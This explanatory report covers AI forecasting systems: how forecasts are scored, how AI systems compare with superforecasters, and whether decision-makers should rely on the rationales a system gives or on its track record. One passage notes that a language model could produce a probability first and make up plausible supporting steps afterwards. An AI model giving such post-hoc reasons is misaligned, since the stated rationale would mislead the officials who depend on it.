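# Explaining AI Forecasts to Decision-Makers and Earning Their Trust

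## Forecasts, explanations and reliance

An AI forecasting system takes a question about the future, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by September, and returns a probability. Most current systems consist of a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and software that searches the news, gathers data, runs the model several times and combines the answers. Many also produce written reasons for the forecast. Officials, managers and doctors who receive such a forecast have to decide how far to act on it.

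A bare number doesn't help them much. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that people making decisions also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely. (De Neufville has been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and so has some stake in the idea that machines can supply this.)

Suppose the system gives a 70% chance of the rate cut. The 70% is the forecast probability. Confidence in the forecast is how solid the basis for that number is, and so how far new information could move it. A 50% forecast for a fair coin is about as solid as forecasts get, but a 50% forecast for a coup in a country nobody has looked into might become 10% or 90% after an afternoon's reading. A driver is a fact or cause that pushes the forecast up or down, such as falling inflation. An indicator is an observable event, named in advance,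 that would change the forecast if it occurred, such as a strong jobs report next month. The rationale is the set of written reasons that come with the number, which may or may not be the considerations that produced it.

### What makes a probability forecast good

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance happen. Checking this takes many cases. Researchers writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the platforms' collective forecasts generally matched event rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

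Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though, and doesn't make forecasts useful. In a spring 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, 33% of the yes/no questions ended in yes, so anyone who answered 33% to every one of them would have had perfect calibration. Useful forecasts also need resolution, the ability to separate events that will happen from events that won't. A forecaster can have resolution with poor calibration, as the forecast-verification guide from the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR points out. For example, a system might give 90% to events that happen 60% of the time, and 50% to events that happen 20% of the time. Its probabilities are far too high, but it gives higher ones to the events that happen more often, and a user who knew its history could correct them.

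The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

Over many questions, the average score breaks down into three parts:

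Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty here depends only on the questions. If 40 out of 100 events happen, uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for every forecaster, and someone who answers 40% throughout scores exactly that. If the forecaster instead gives 70% to fifty of the events, 35 of which happen, and 10% to the other fifty, 5 of which happen, calibration is still perfect and the score drops to 0.15. The improvement of 0.09 is resolution. If the forecaster gives 90% instead of 70% to the same fifty events, resolution stays the same, but overconfidence adds 0.02 and the score rises to 0.17.

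The squaring also makes exaggeration a bad strategy. Someone who believes 70% and reports 90% worsens their own expected score from 0.21 to 0.25.

### One outcome settles very little

Unlike a quiz answer, a 70% forecast can't be marked right or wrong from a single outcome. Even when the forecast is exactly right, the event should fail to happen three times in ten. Only forecasts of 0% and 100% can be proven wrong by a single outcome.

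A single event provides almost no evidence of which forecaster is better. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) cites the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, for which its superforecasters held at 100% for a rate cut, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system that the *Financial Times* was testing dipped below 90%. The Fed cut rates, so on the Brier score, where lower is better, a 100% forecast scored 0 and a 90% forecast scored 0.01. Had the Fed held rates, the scores would have been 1.00 and 0.81. Good Judgment also says that its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on Fed decisions, which would be real evidence of skill.

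Even a hundred outcomes give only a rough measure of a forecaster's calibration. If a forecaster's 70% forecasts are exactly right, between 61 and 79 of the events will happen in about 95% of runs of 100 such forecasts. A run of that length can't distinguish a true 70% from a true 65%, which is why building and testing a long enough record is a separate subject.

### Where AI forecasting stands

Metaculus runs a tournament series called FutureEval, in which a team of its best human forecasters (the "Pros") and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. The head-to-head score on a yes/no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate. If the bots gave the actual outcome 69% and the Pros gave it 70%, the bots score −1.4.

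| Season | Bot team's average score | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring comparison rests on 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. Metaculus warns in its analysis that this should not be read as a tie, because 99 questions are too few to establish that the true gap is zero. The Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average came out nearly level. Individually, the Pros still looked stronger, with nine of the ten ahead of every bot. By the summer that had fallen to four of ten, as Wilson (2026) reported on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The result depends heavily on which bots are chosen, and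 a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms ("market questions") and others from data series such as economic statistics or share prices ("dataset questions"). In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, the leader, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. Values that high mean the institute couldn't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

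Good Judgment objected, with some reason. The human scores date from a single round in 2024, and the institute concedes that its extrapolation from them gets less reliable with time (it planned a new human round for autumn 2026). The superforecasters in that round worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment also suspects that models copy market prices, because forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. It also argued that the Pros on Metaculus had led every season "by a large margin", but the spring and summer results have since undercut that argument.

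The concern about copying market prices applies to human forecasters too. Dominus (2026) found that, on the ForecastBench leaderboard as of August 11, 442 forecasters had done worse on market questions than the market price available to them. None had reliably beaten it, including Cassi's system and the superforecaster median. A lead on market questions is therefore weak evidence of how a system would do on an official's own question, which usually has no market to consult. The dataset questions are better evidence, and 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on them in the institute's preliminary leaderboard. But these questions also give the most advantage to forecasters who can look up many numbers quickly.

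On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems are about level with very good human forecasters. Alexander (2026) goes a little further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that they "equal or beat" such forecasters, and sees the open problem as how this success decays on less traditional questions. Conditional questions are one example, and decision-makers ask a lot of them: if a given party wins the election, how does that change the chance of a stock market crash?

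### Trust and reliance

People don't necessarily rely on a good forecast when they have one. The standard starting point is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of using the machine or following its output. Beliefs about the machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because they trust their own judgement even less.

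People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew didn't step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. They want trust to match what the machine can do. It should also be specific, so that a person might trust a system's forecasts of inflation but not of coups.

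In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people online to play staff in a university support office and judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was wrong for four of the students. Afterwards, participants filled in a trust questionnaire. The correlation between reported trust and the rate of agreement with the AI was 0.25, so differences in reported trust accounted for only about 6% of the differences in agreement. An organisation that surveys its staff about whether they trust a forecasting tool will learn little about whether they follow it.

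### Appropriate reliance, counted

Lee and See never explicitly define appropriate reliance. In later work, it usually means following each piece of advice that is right and rejecting each piece that is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice.

Suppose an AI makes 100 yes/no forecasts and gets 80 right. Two officials, Ana and Ben, see the same forecasts and can accept or override each one. Because the questions are yes/no, overriding a wrong forecast gives the right answer. Ben finds the system more persuasive than Ana does.

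| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right calls accepted (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong calls overridden (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Agreement with the AI | 86 | 95 |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 83 |
| Underreliance | 5% | 1.25% |
| Overreliance | 50% | 80% |

Ben agrees with the AI more often than Ana does but is right less often. Because he was more persuaded, he accepted three more correct forecasts but missed six more chances to catch a wrong one. Error recovery, the share of wrong advice that a person rejects in favour of the right answer, is 50% for Ana and 20% for Ben. Anyone who measured only agreement would count Ben as the success. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, makes the same general point that use or acceptance alone can't show whether reliance is well judged.

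Ana's habits lead to more correct decisions than Ben's only when the AI is right less than about 89% of the time. If the AI is right 95 times in 100 and both people accept and override its advice at the same rates as before, Ana gets about 93 decisions right and Ben gets about 95. A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch and gives more correct advice that people might needlessly override. If its errors follow no pattern that a person could spot, people can't tell which advice to override. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) note in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that in that case people should always follow the AI if it does better than they do on average, and never if it does worse.

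Schemmer and colleagues also noted that tables like the one above don't show whether Ana accepted a correct call because she weighed the advice well or because she already held the same opinion. To tell these apart, experimenters ask for a first answer, show the advice, then ask for a final answer. They can then count how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started out right resist incorrect advice. In a task about spotting fake hotel reviews, 100 people who saw the AI's verdicts with no explanation switched in 30% of the first kind of case and resisted in 72% of the second. However, asking for a first answer can itself change behaviour. In Spillner and colleagues' study, it made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

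### When the advice is a probability

People usually move part of the way towards a forecast rather than accepting or overriding it outright. Weight on advice measures this shift as a fraction of the distance between the person's first estimate and the advice. If an official puts the chance of a rate cut at 40%, sees a system's forecast of 70%, and settles on 55%, the weight on advice is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the official ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it entirely. The measure is misleading when the first estimate is already close to the advice. For example, moving from 68% to 72% after advice of 70% gives a weight of 2, although the estimate rose by only 4 percentage points.

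The outcome can't show whether 0.5 was the right amount, because the same move on the same evidence can improve or worsen the official's Brier score depending on what the central bank does. If the cut comes, the score improves from 0.36 to 0.20. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.16 to 0.30.

The sensible test is the expected score. If the true chance was 70%, moving to 55% cut the official's expected score from 0.30 to 0.23, and moving all the way to 70% would have cut it to 0.21. If the true chance was 40%, the official should not have moved. Nobody knows the true chance on a single question, so "wrong advice" can't mean the same thing for forecasts as it does for Ana and Ben. Overreliance on a forecast has to mean giving it more weight than the evidence available at the time could justify. That evidence may be the system's past accuracy on similar questions, the official's own past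 accuracy, or something in the reasons given for this forecast.

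## The case for giving reasons with every forecast

An official who receives a forecast of 70% and nothing else can adopt it, ignore it or move their own estimate part of the way towards it, with only past accuracy as a guide. People who want reasons with every forecast think past accuracy isn't enough, because without reasons the official can't check the number, properly combine it with what they already know, or defend the decision later.

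When a forecast comes with reasons, an official can look for mistakes in them before the outcome is known. For example, if the system expects a rate cut because inflation fell in May, but the statistics office has since revised the May figure upwards, the official can see that the forecast relies on an outdated figure. The outcome comes too late to serve as a check, and a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the forecast was.

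A bare number is hard to combine with other knowledge because it doesn't show what the system has already taken into account. Suppose the official has heard that an influential member of the central bank's board now opposes a cut, and thinks such news is three times as likely if no cut is coming as if one is. If the system didn't have this news, the odds of a cut should go from 7:3 to 7:9, and the forecast from 70% to about 44%. If the system had already counted it, the official should stay at 70%.

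Few ministers or judges will accept "the system gave it 70%" as a defense of a decision. Baruch Fischhoff makes a similar argument about scientific advice in *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He writes that decision-makers need to know how solid the science they rely on is, or their opponents may attack where they don't expect it. He also thinks that expert knowledge can do harm if it makes people too confident, or if experts offer it so hesitantly that people listen to overstated claims instead.

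### Confidence, drivers and indicators

On this view, a forecasting system should disclose its confidence in the forecast, the main drivers behind it, and the indicators to watch. Its confidence helps an official decide whether to act now or find out more. The official can check the drivers for errors and see what the system has already taken into account. The drivers can also show where to intervene. If staff sickness is the main reason to expect an overloaded hospital, extra beds won't help much. The indicators help the official judge when to reopen the decision, provided the system can name good ones, which researchers can test.

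A 20% chance of a strike is different from low confidence in that estimate. Low confidence doesn't make the strike any more or less likely, but it can change what the official should do.

Suppose one forecast gives a 20% chance of drought next year in a region where 20 of the last 100 years were dry. Another gives a 20% chance of a strike at a port, but nobody has called the union yet. In each case, a precaution costs $3 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million. Someone who has to decide today should skip both precautions, because each costs more than the expected loss of $2 million.

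The difference matters if the decision can wait a week. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a few phone calls would raise the strike forecast to 80%, and an 80% chance that they would lower it to 5%, which averages out to the current 20%. If the forecast rises, the company pays $3 million for the precaution. If it falls, the company accepts an expected loss of $0.5 million. The average cost is $1 million instead of $2 million, so the phone calls are worth up to $1 million, while another week with the rainfall records is worth nothing. Experiments can test whether people respond this sensibly to a stated confidence.

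### The rule for American intelligence analysts

Since 2007, a directive known as ICD 203 has required US intelligence analysts to state their confidence and explain the basis for it. According to the National Intelligence University, several intelligence estimates had used confidence language without explaining it, including the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that preceded the Iraq war. In 2004, Congress had already ordered evaluations of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty or confidence.

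The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the agencies. The later version of the directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood and strongly encourages them not to mix the two:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
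| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on the logic and evidence behind a judgement. Analysts must not put a label such as "high confidence" in the same sentence as a likelihood. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule. Readers could easily take it as a strong assurance that no attack is coming, when the analysts meant they had good evidence for a 40% chance of one.

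ODNI also wants analysts to say where the uncertainty comes from, such as old or incomplete information. They have to separate what the sources reported from what they assumed, and explain what follows if an important assumption turns out to be wrong. Under the directive, they also have to identify indicators, which are events that would change the level of uncertainty, the judgement itself or the likelihood of an alternative.

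Analysts also have to explain why a judgement has changed since the last report. Such explanations would be especially useful with an AI system that an official can run again every morning. A drop from 70% to 55% might be due to a bad jobs report, or it might just be random variation between runs.

The verbal scale is a poor fit for such systems. Forecasts of 21% and 44% both count as "unlikely", and 20% falls on the boundary between two terms. A system can print the number instead. ICD 203 is a set of rules written after a very damaging failure. It shows what a large organisation wanted from its analysts, but not whether the disclosures led to better decisions.

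### Three kinds of confidence

ICD 203 allows analysts to base their confidence on several factors, including how many sources they have and how well they understand the topic. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, object to similar mixtures of factors in the guidelines of two US intelligence bodies. For instance, they don't see why the number of sources should matter in itself, because one decisive source can be enough. They propose splitting confidence into three parts.

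*Reliability of available evidence* is how much a judgement rests on facts about the case rather than on the analyst's prior assumptions. Before any tests, a doctor can tell a patient that she probably doesn't have a certain disease because it is rare. After many negative tests, the doctor would say much the same thing, but based on evidence about her.

The *range of reasonable opinion* is how much sensible people could differ about the probability. It can be wide even when the evidence is good. Climate scientists, for example, run detailed simulations and still reach substantially different conclusions if they use different models or data.

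*Responsiveness to new information* is how much analysts expect their estimate to change with further study, given the time and money available. It can be low even when a forecast has a weak basis. One of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples is the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030. Any answer relies heavily on speculation, and reasonable people will disagree about it, but more study is unlikely to change many minds soon.

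Friedman and Zeckhauser show that all of these could be given as numbers, although they don't insist on it. The analyst starts by spreading their belief over every probability, from 0% to 100%, that might be the right estimate on the current evidence. The width of that spread is the range of reasonable opinion. To measure reliability, the analyst compares the spread with the one they would have reached if they had started with no leaning towards any hypothesis. A small difference means that prior assumptions have little effect on the spread. Responsiveness is the analyst's uncertainty about what the estimate will be at some later date. In the port example, the forecast will be either 5% or 80% after the phone calls, which gives a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, compared with zero for the drought.

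Ten runs of an AI system can agree closely on a question that divides experts, because the runs share the same training and may well find the same articles. The spread of their answers can therefore understate the range of reasonable opinion.

Two presidential decisions show why the distinctions matter. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed George W. Bush on al-Kibar, a nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden had little doubt that it belonged to a weapons programme, but analysts couldn't find the programme's other parts, so he could offer that judgement only "with low confidence". Bush decided not to strike, because his policy of preemption required an imminent threat. Waiting also carried little risk, since the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material and the agencies could keep studying it.

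Barack Obama had only circumstantial evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and his analysts disagreed about how likely it was. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. Morell told Obama that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after recent successes, whereas the mistakes over Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama had asked for more information in autumn 2010, but by the following spring the agencies had run out of ways to get it, and the occupants might leave at any time. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed was how much new information could be expected to alter the estimate, and that this was decisive.

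These accounts rely heavily on the memoirs of Hayden and Morell, and politicians have many reasons for what they do. To get better evidence, Friedman and Zeckhauser ran an experiment with 223 military officers and civilian officials at the US National War College. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. Each scenario gave one of two probabilities 15 percentage points apart, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the compound. It also randomly described each of the three kinds of confidence as high or low. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate whether to approve the action, whether to gather more information first, whether acting would be ethically problematic and whether it would be hard to defend to the public.

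The probability and each kind of confidence had a statistically significant effect on at least two of the four ratings. On approval of the action, the reliability of the evidence just missed significance (p = 0.06) and the other three had clear effects. Responsiveness had at least twice as much effect on the wish to gather more information as on any other rating, which is what the theory predicts. These are the average ratings for that wish:

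| | More study could change the assessment | More study would not change it much |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When more study could change the assessment, participants wanted to wait whether or not the analysts disagreed. When it couldn't, disagreement raised the rating for waiting by 0.70. Friedman and Zeckhauser see this as a sensible two-step rule: people first ask whether they would learn anything by waiting, and if not, they still hesitate when the experts are divided. A less favorable reading is that participants wanted to wait for the analysts to agree, even though they had just learned that this wouldn't happen. The experiment can't settle which reading is right because the scenarios had no right answers. It shows that professionals notice the three kinds of confidence and use them differently, but not that they make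 better decisions as a result.

In a second study, Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether untrained people could produce such statements. They paid 1,000 people online to forecast political events and rate each kind of confidence on a five-point scale. Participants gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the ratings differed by three points or more. On all but one question, at least one kind of confidence differed significantly from what the person's other answers would predict. So the ratings weren't just noise, though they could still be wrong.

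### The "rationale-shaped hole"

A co-founder of FutureSearch, which sells forecasts from an AI system, argues in *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (2024) that the facts, reasons and models behind a forecast are often more valuable than the number, and that readers rarely see them. For example, when Good Judgment published the views of 50 superforecasters on the origins of Covid-19, it reported that they had used base rates and scientific evidence but did not specify them.

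The co-founder mostly blames incentives. Tournaments need many questions to identify the best forecasters, so entrants face 30 to 50 and can't spend ten hours on each. Even in a Forecasting Research Institute project focused on the risk of human extinction from AI, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half per question. That may be enough time to arrive at a good number but not to write an explanation that would persuade anyone else.

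Models are the least familiar of the three things that readers are missing. A model here can be as simple as multiplying together the chances that a bill passes each of three committees. A reader who thinks one of the chances is too high can change it and see how the forecast changes, whereas they can only agree or disagree with a page of prose. In 2024, FutureSearch found that language models struggled to write really good reasons but were useful for building simple models like this.

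In the comments, a FutureSearch employee added a technical argument for giving reasons. Suppose several advisers each tell a president that there is a 70% chance that a terrorist leader is in a certain place. If they all read the same report, the probability is still about 70%. If three of them started from even odds and had entirely separate evidence, the odds multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, and the probability is 93%. The president has to ask what the estimates are based on to know which case applies.

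Some people outside forecasting do seem to want reasons. The co-founder reports that senior people often glance at the calibration chart, nod, and then ask how to use the forecast. Google DeepMind hired a group of forecasters even though it already had Metaculus forecasts on the same topics and a large internal prediction market. Another commenter wrote that Dominic Cummings, who worked in the British government during the pandemic, found explanations of how the virus might spread and what to do about it more useful than forecasts of case numbers. These are anecdotes, some of them from a company that sells what the executives are asking for, and people don't always ask for what would help them most.

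One critic in the comments pointed out that rationales take effort to produce, that people get plenty of use out of weather forecasts without them, and that bare numbers can show when opinion is shifting and where forecasters disagree. The co-founder granted the point about shifts but was more sceptical about bare election forecasts, because a campaign deciding where to spend its advertising money needs a model of how voters behave. The critic also suspected that some people ask for reasons because they don't trust the numbers. If so, reasons written by an AI might only change the complaint from "they made it up" to "the AI hallucinated it".

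### What AI developers ask of their models

The companies that build the underlying models have their own norms. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage that allows the model to bring up overlooked consequences and help users reflect, but not to treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

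Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is more explicit about calibration. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its confidence and reasoning, and to show reasoning that reflects what actually drives its behaviour. Mowshowitz describes the constitution as focused more on character and virtue, and the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules.

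Both documents support disclosure in general, but neither is a forecasting standard like ICD 203. A model could be fully honest about its uncertainty and never name an indicator. Models also don't always do what the documents ask. OpenAI has measured how often its models comply with the Model Spec as a whole, and the rates ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time.

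### A forecast about the common cold

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example of what a current system discloses. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system about Intercept, a philanthropic project that aims to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. He asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8.

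The explanation Alexander quotes identifies the drivers of the forecast well. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of work on vaccines have failed. Intercept expects to need at least five to seven years to bring products to market, which leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use. Many people won't bother with a regular nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. The United States doesn't routinely count colds, so even a real drop of more than half might be hard to demonstrate.

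The quoted explanation includes no statement of confidence and no indicators. All four drivers push the forecast down, but the explanation omits how much each one matters. It also describes halving colds "without transformative AI acceleration" as extremely hard. Someone who expects AI to transform medicine in the 2030s would need to know whether the 7% includes the chance of such an acceleration.

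The problem of counting colds also matters because a philanthropist cares whether people get fewer colds, but the forecast may be partly about whether anyone can prove it. Alexander also asked a human superforecaster, who gave 5–10% depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording.

The right-hand column below shows what a fuller answer might look like. Everything in it is invented for illustration except the other forecasters' numbers, which Alexander reports.

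| Disclosure | In the quoted explanation | Illustrative addition |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Four, without sizes | A product works against enough viruses (40%); it is on sale in time (50%); enough people use it to halve colds (50%); the data can show this (70%). Multiplied together: 7% |
| Reliability of evidence | Not stated | Good on past failures, thin on the new methods |
| Range of reasonable opinion | Not stated | Fairly narrow: 8.8% from Preseen's AI system, 5–10% from the human superforecaster |
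| Responsiveness | Not stated | Low this year, high once large trials report |
| Indicators | None | A large trial by 2032 in which a spray prevents most colds: up to about 16%. No product in large trials by 2033: down to about 1% |

With these additions, a funder could see that another month of research probably wouldn't change the forecast, and that the chance of colds halving is 10% if proof isn't required. A funder who had run vaccination campaigns and expected much better uptake could raise the probability of that step from 50% to 80% and get a forecast of 11%.

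But someone who knows nothing about colds can find four percentages that multiply to 7%. A language model could generate the 7% first and fill in the steps afterwards, and the explanation would look just as convincing.

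## The case for trusting the record instead of the reasons

People wrote convincing explanations for bad forecasts long before language models did. Some researchers conclude that trust in a forecaster should depend on its record of forecasts published before the outcomes and graded afterwards. On this view, an official who receives a 70% forecast should ask how often the system's earlier 70% forecasts came true, and on what kinds of question, before reading the rationale.

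Much of the inspiration comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Credentials couldn't show which of them to believe, but forecasting tournaments offered another way to find out. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes them as competitions on a level playing field that reveal which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate on which topics.

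At a conference at Harvard in June 2026, Tetlock said that people are often very bad at predicting events but very confident in the explanations they come up with afterwards. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), he blamed hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened. If a coup succeeds, an analyst who gave it a 20% chance of succeeding can explain the next morning why it was bound to, and could have explained its failure just as easily.

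Tetlock was describing explanations given after the event, whereas a rationale comes before it. To apply his remark to rationales, one has to assume that the same talent for arranging facts into a story produces both, and that readers are no better at seeing through one than the other. That's plausible, but researchers have to test it by comparing rationales with past accuracy.

Tetlock also complained about phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. Famous experts have little reason to be more precise, because they can lose their status in a scored contest and can at best hope for a tie. An AI system has no status to protect and can answer a thousand questions overnight, so building a record for one should be much easier, although the company selling it may be reluctant to have it scored.

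Records are useful only if accuracy lasts, and for people it seems to. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) report growing evidence in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that forecasters with very accurate records tend to stay accurate.

### The same argument in medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Other treatments had good explanations but hurt people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers had expected to protect them. They got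 more lung cancer than the control group, and more of them died.

Critics of explainability conclude that in fields where people understand causes poorly, verifying that something works matters more than knowing why. A hospital that chooses a less accurate diagnostic system because doctors can follow its reasoning will miss diseases that the other system would have caught. Some of these critics have called the preference for explainable systems a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against this charge. One argument for interpretability is that an accurate system can't help patients if doctors refuse to use it.

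Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a narrower argument in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. Advocates hope that explanations will build trust, make decisions transparent and reduce bias. Ghassemi and colleagues think that current methods are unlikely to achieve this for decisions about individual patients, and that thorough testing is a more direct way to achieve it. Better methods could weaken this objection, but they might not fix another problem Ghassemi raises. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, her research suggests that people see explainable AI as more trustworthy even when it is less accurate.

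One weakness in the comparison with medicine is that a foreign ministry has few similar cases on which to test a system. A hospital sees thousands of patients with the same disease, but a ministry may see three or four coups a year, each with its own causes.

### Trustworthiness that outsiders can check

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trustworthiness matters more than trust, which is only a response to it. In the Holberg Prize's interview *What ought we do?*, she says the difficult part is matching the two, so that people trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who don't. A company that aims to "increase trust" in its forecasts has the wrong goal, because it could succeed without making the forecasts any better. It should give people the means to judge for themselves. O'Neill's standard for this is "intelligent openness", which requires information to be accessible, intelligible,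 usable and assessable. A ten-page rationale may meet the first three conditions and still leave an official unable to assess whether it is right.

*Should We Trust Algorithms?* (Spiegelhalter, 2020) separates claims made by an algorithm from claims made about it. "There is a 70% chance of a rate cut" is a claim by the system. "Events that this system gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time" is a claim about it. An official who knows little about central banking can't do much to check the first claim, but anyone with a list of the system's past forecasts and their outcomes can check the second.

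Spiegelhalter, however, wants explanations of individual outputs as well as a record. In a 2018 lecture, *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, he said these should include what drove the conclusion and whether the case falls within the system's competence. He added that researchers need to test the explanations, because they may confuse or mislead people.

He proposes four phases of testing, modelled on drug trials. Developers first measure performance on test cases, compare the system with humans in a laboratory, run controlled trials of its effects, and finally monitor it in routine use. A forecasting record mostly belongs to the first two phases, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts improve anyone's decisions.

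One of Spiegelhalter's examples is a trial of a computer program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, with 40 junior doctors and more than 5,000 patients. The program was right only 64% of the time, and less than half the time when it diagnosed appendicitis. It very rarely corrected a wrong first diagnosis. Anyone judging it by accuracy alone would have rejected it, yet admissions and operations fell by more than 45% among patients whose pain had no specific cause. Spiegelhalter credits the forms and the computer with encouraging junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis.

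### How to build a record

The first step is to write questions that someone can grade. "Will the bank announce a lower main rate by 30 September?" can be graded, while "Will the central bank loosen policy soon?" is too vague. Someone other than the forecaster should fix the list, and the forecaster should have to answer every question on it. Otherwise, forecasters can improve their scores by skipping hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 can expect to improve it only by answering questions where the chance is below 20% or above 80%, even if they know the exact probability for every question they skip. The ForecastBench leaderboard guards against this by requiring models to answer 95% of the questions and counting any missing forecast as 50%, according to *The copier line*,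 an analysis of the leaderboard's market scores.

Every forecast needs a time stamp from before the outcome, stored where the developer can't change it. If a forecast has to stay secret, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the file. When the developer releases the file later, anyone can recompute the code and check whether the forecast has been edited.

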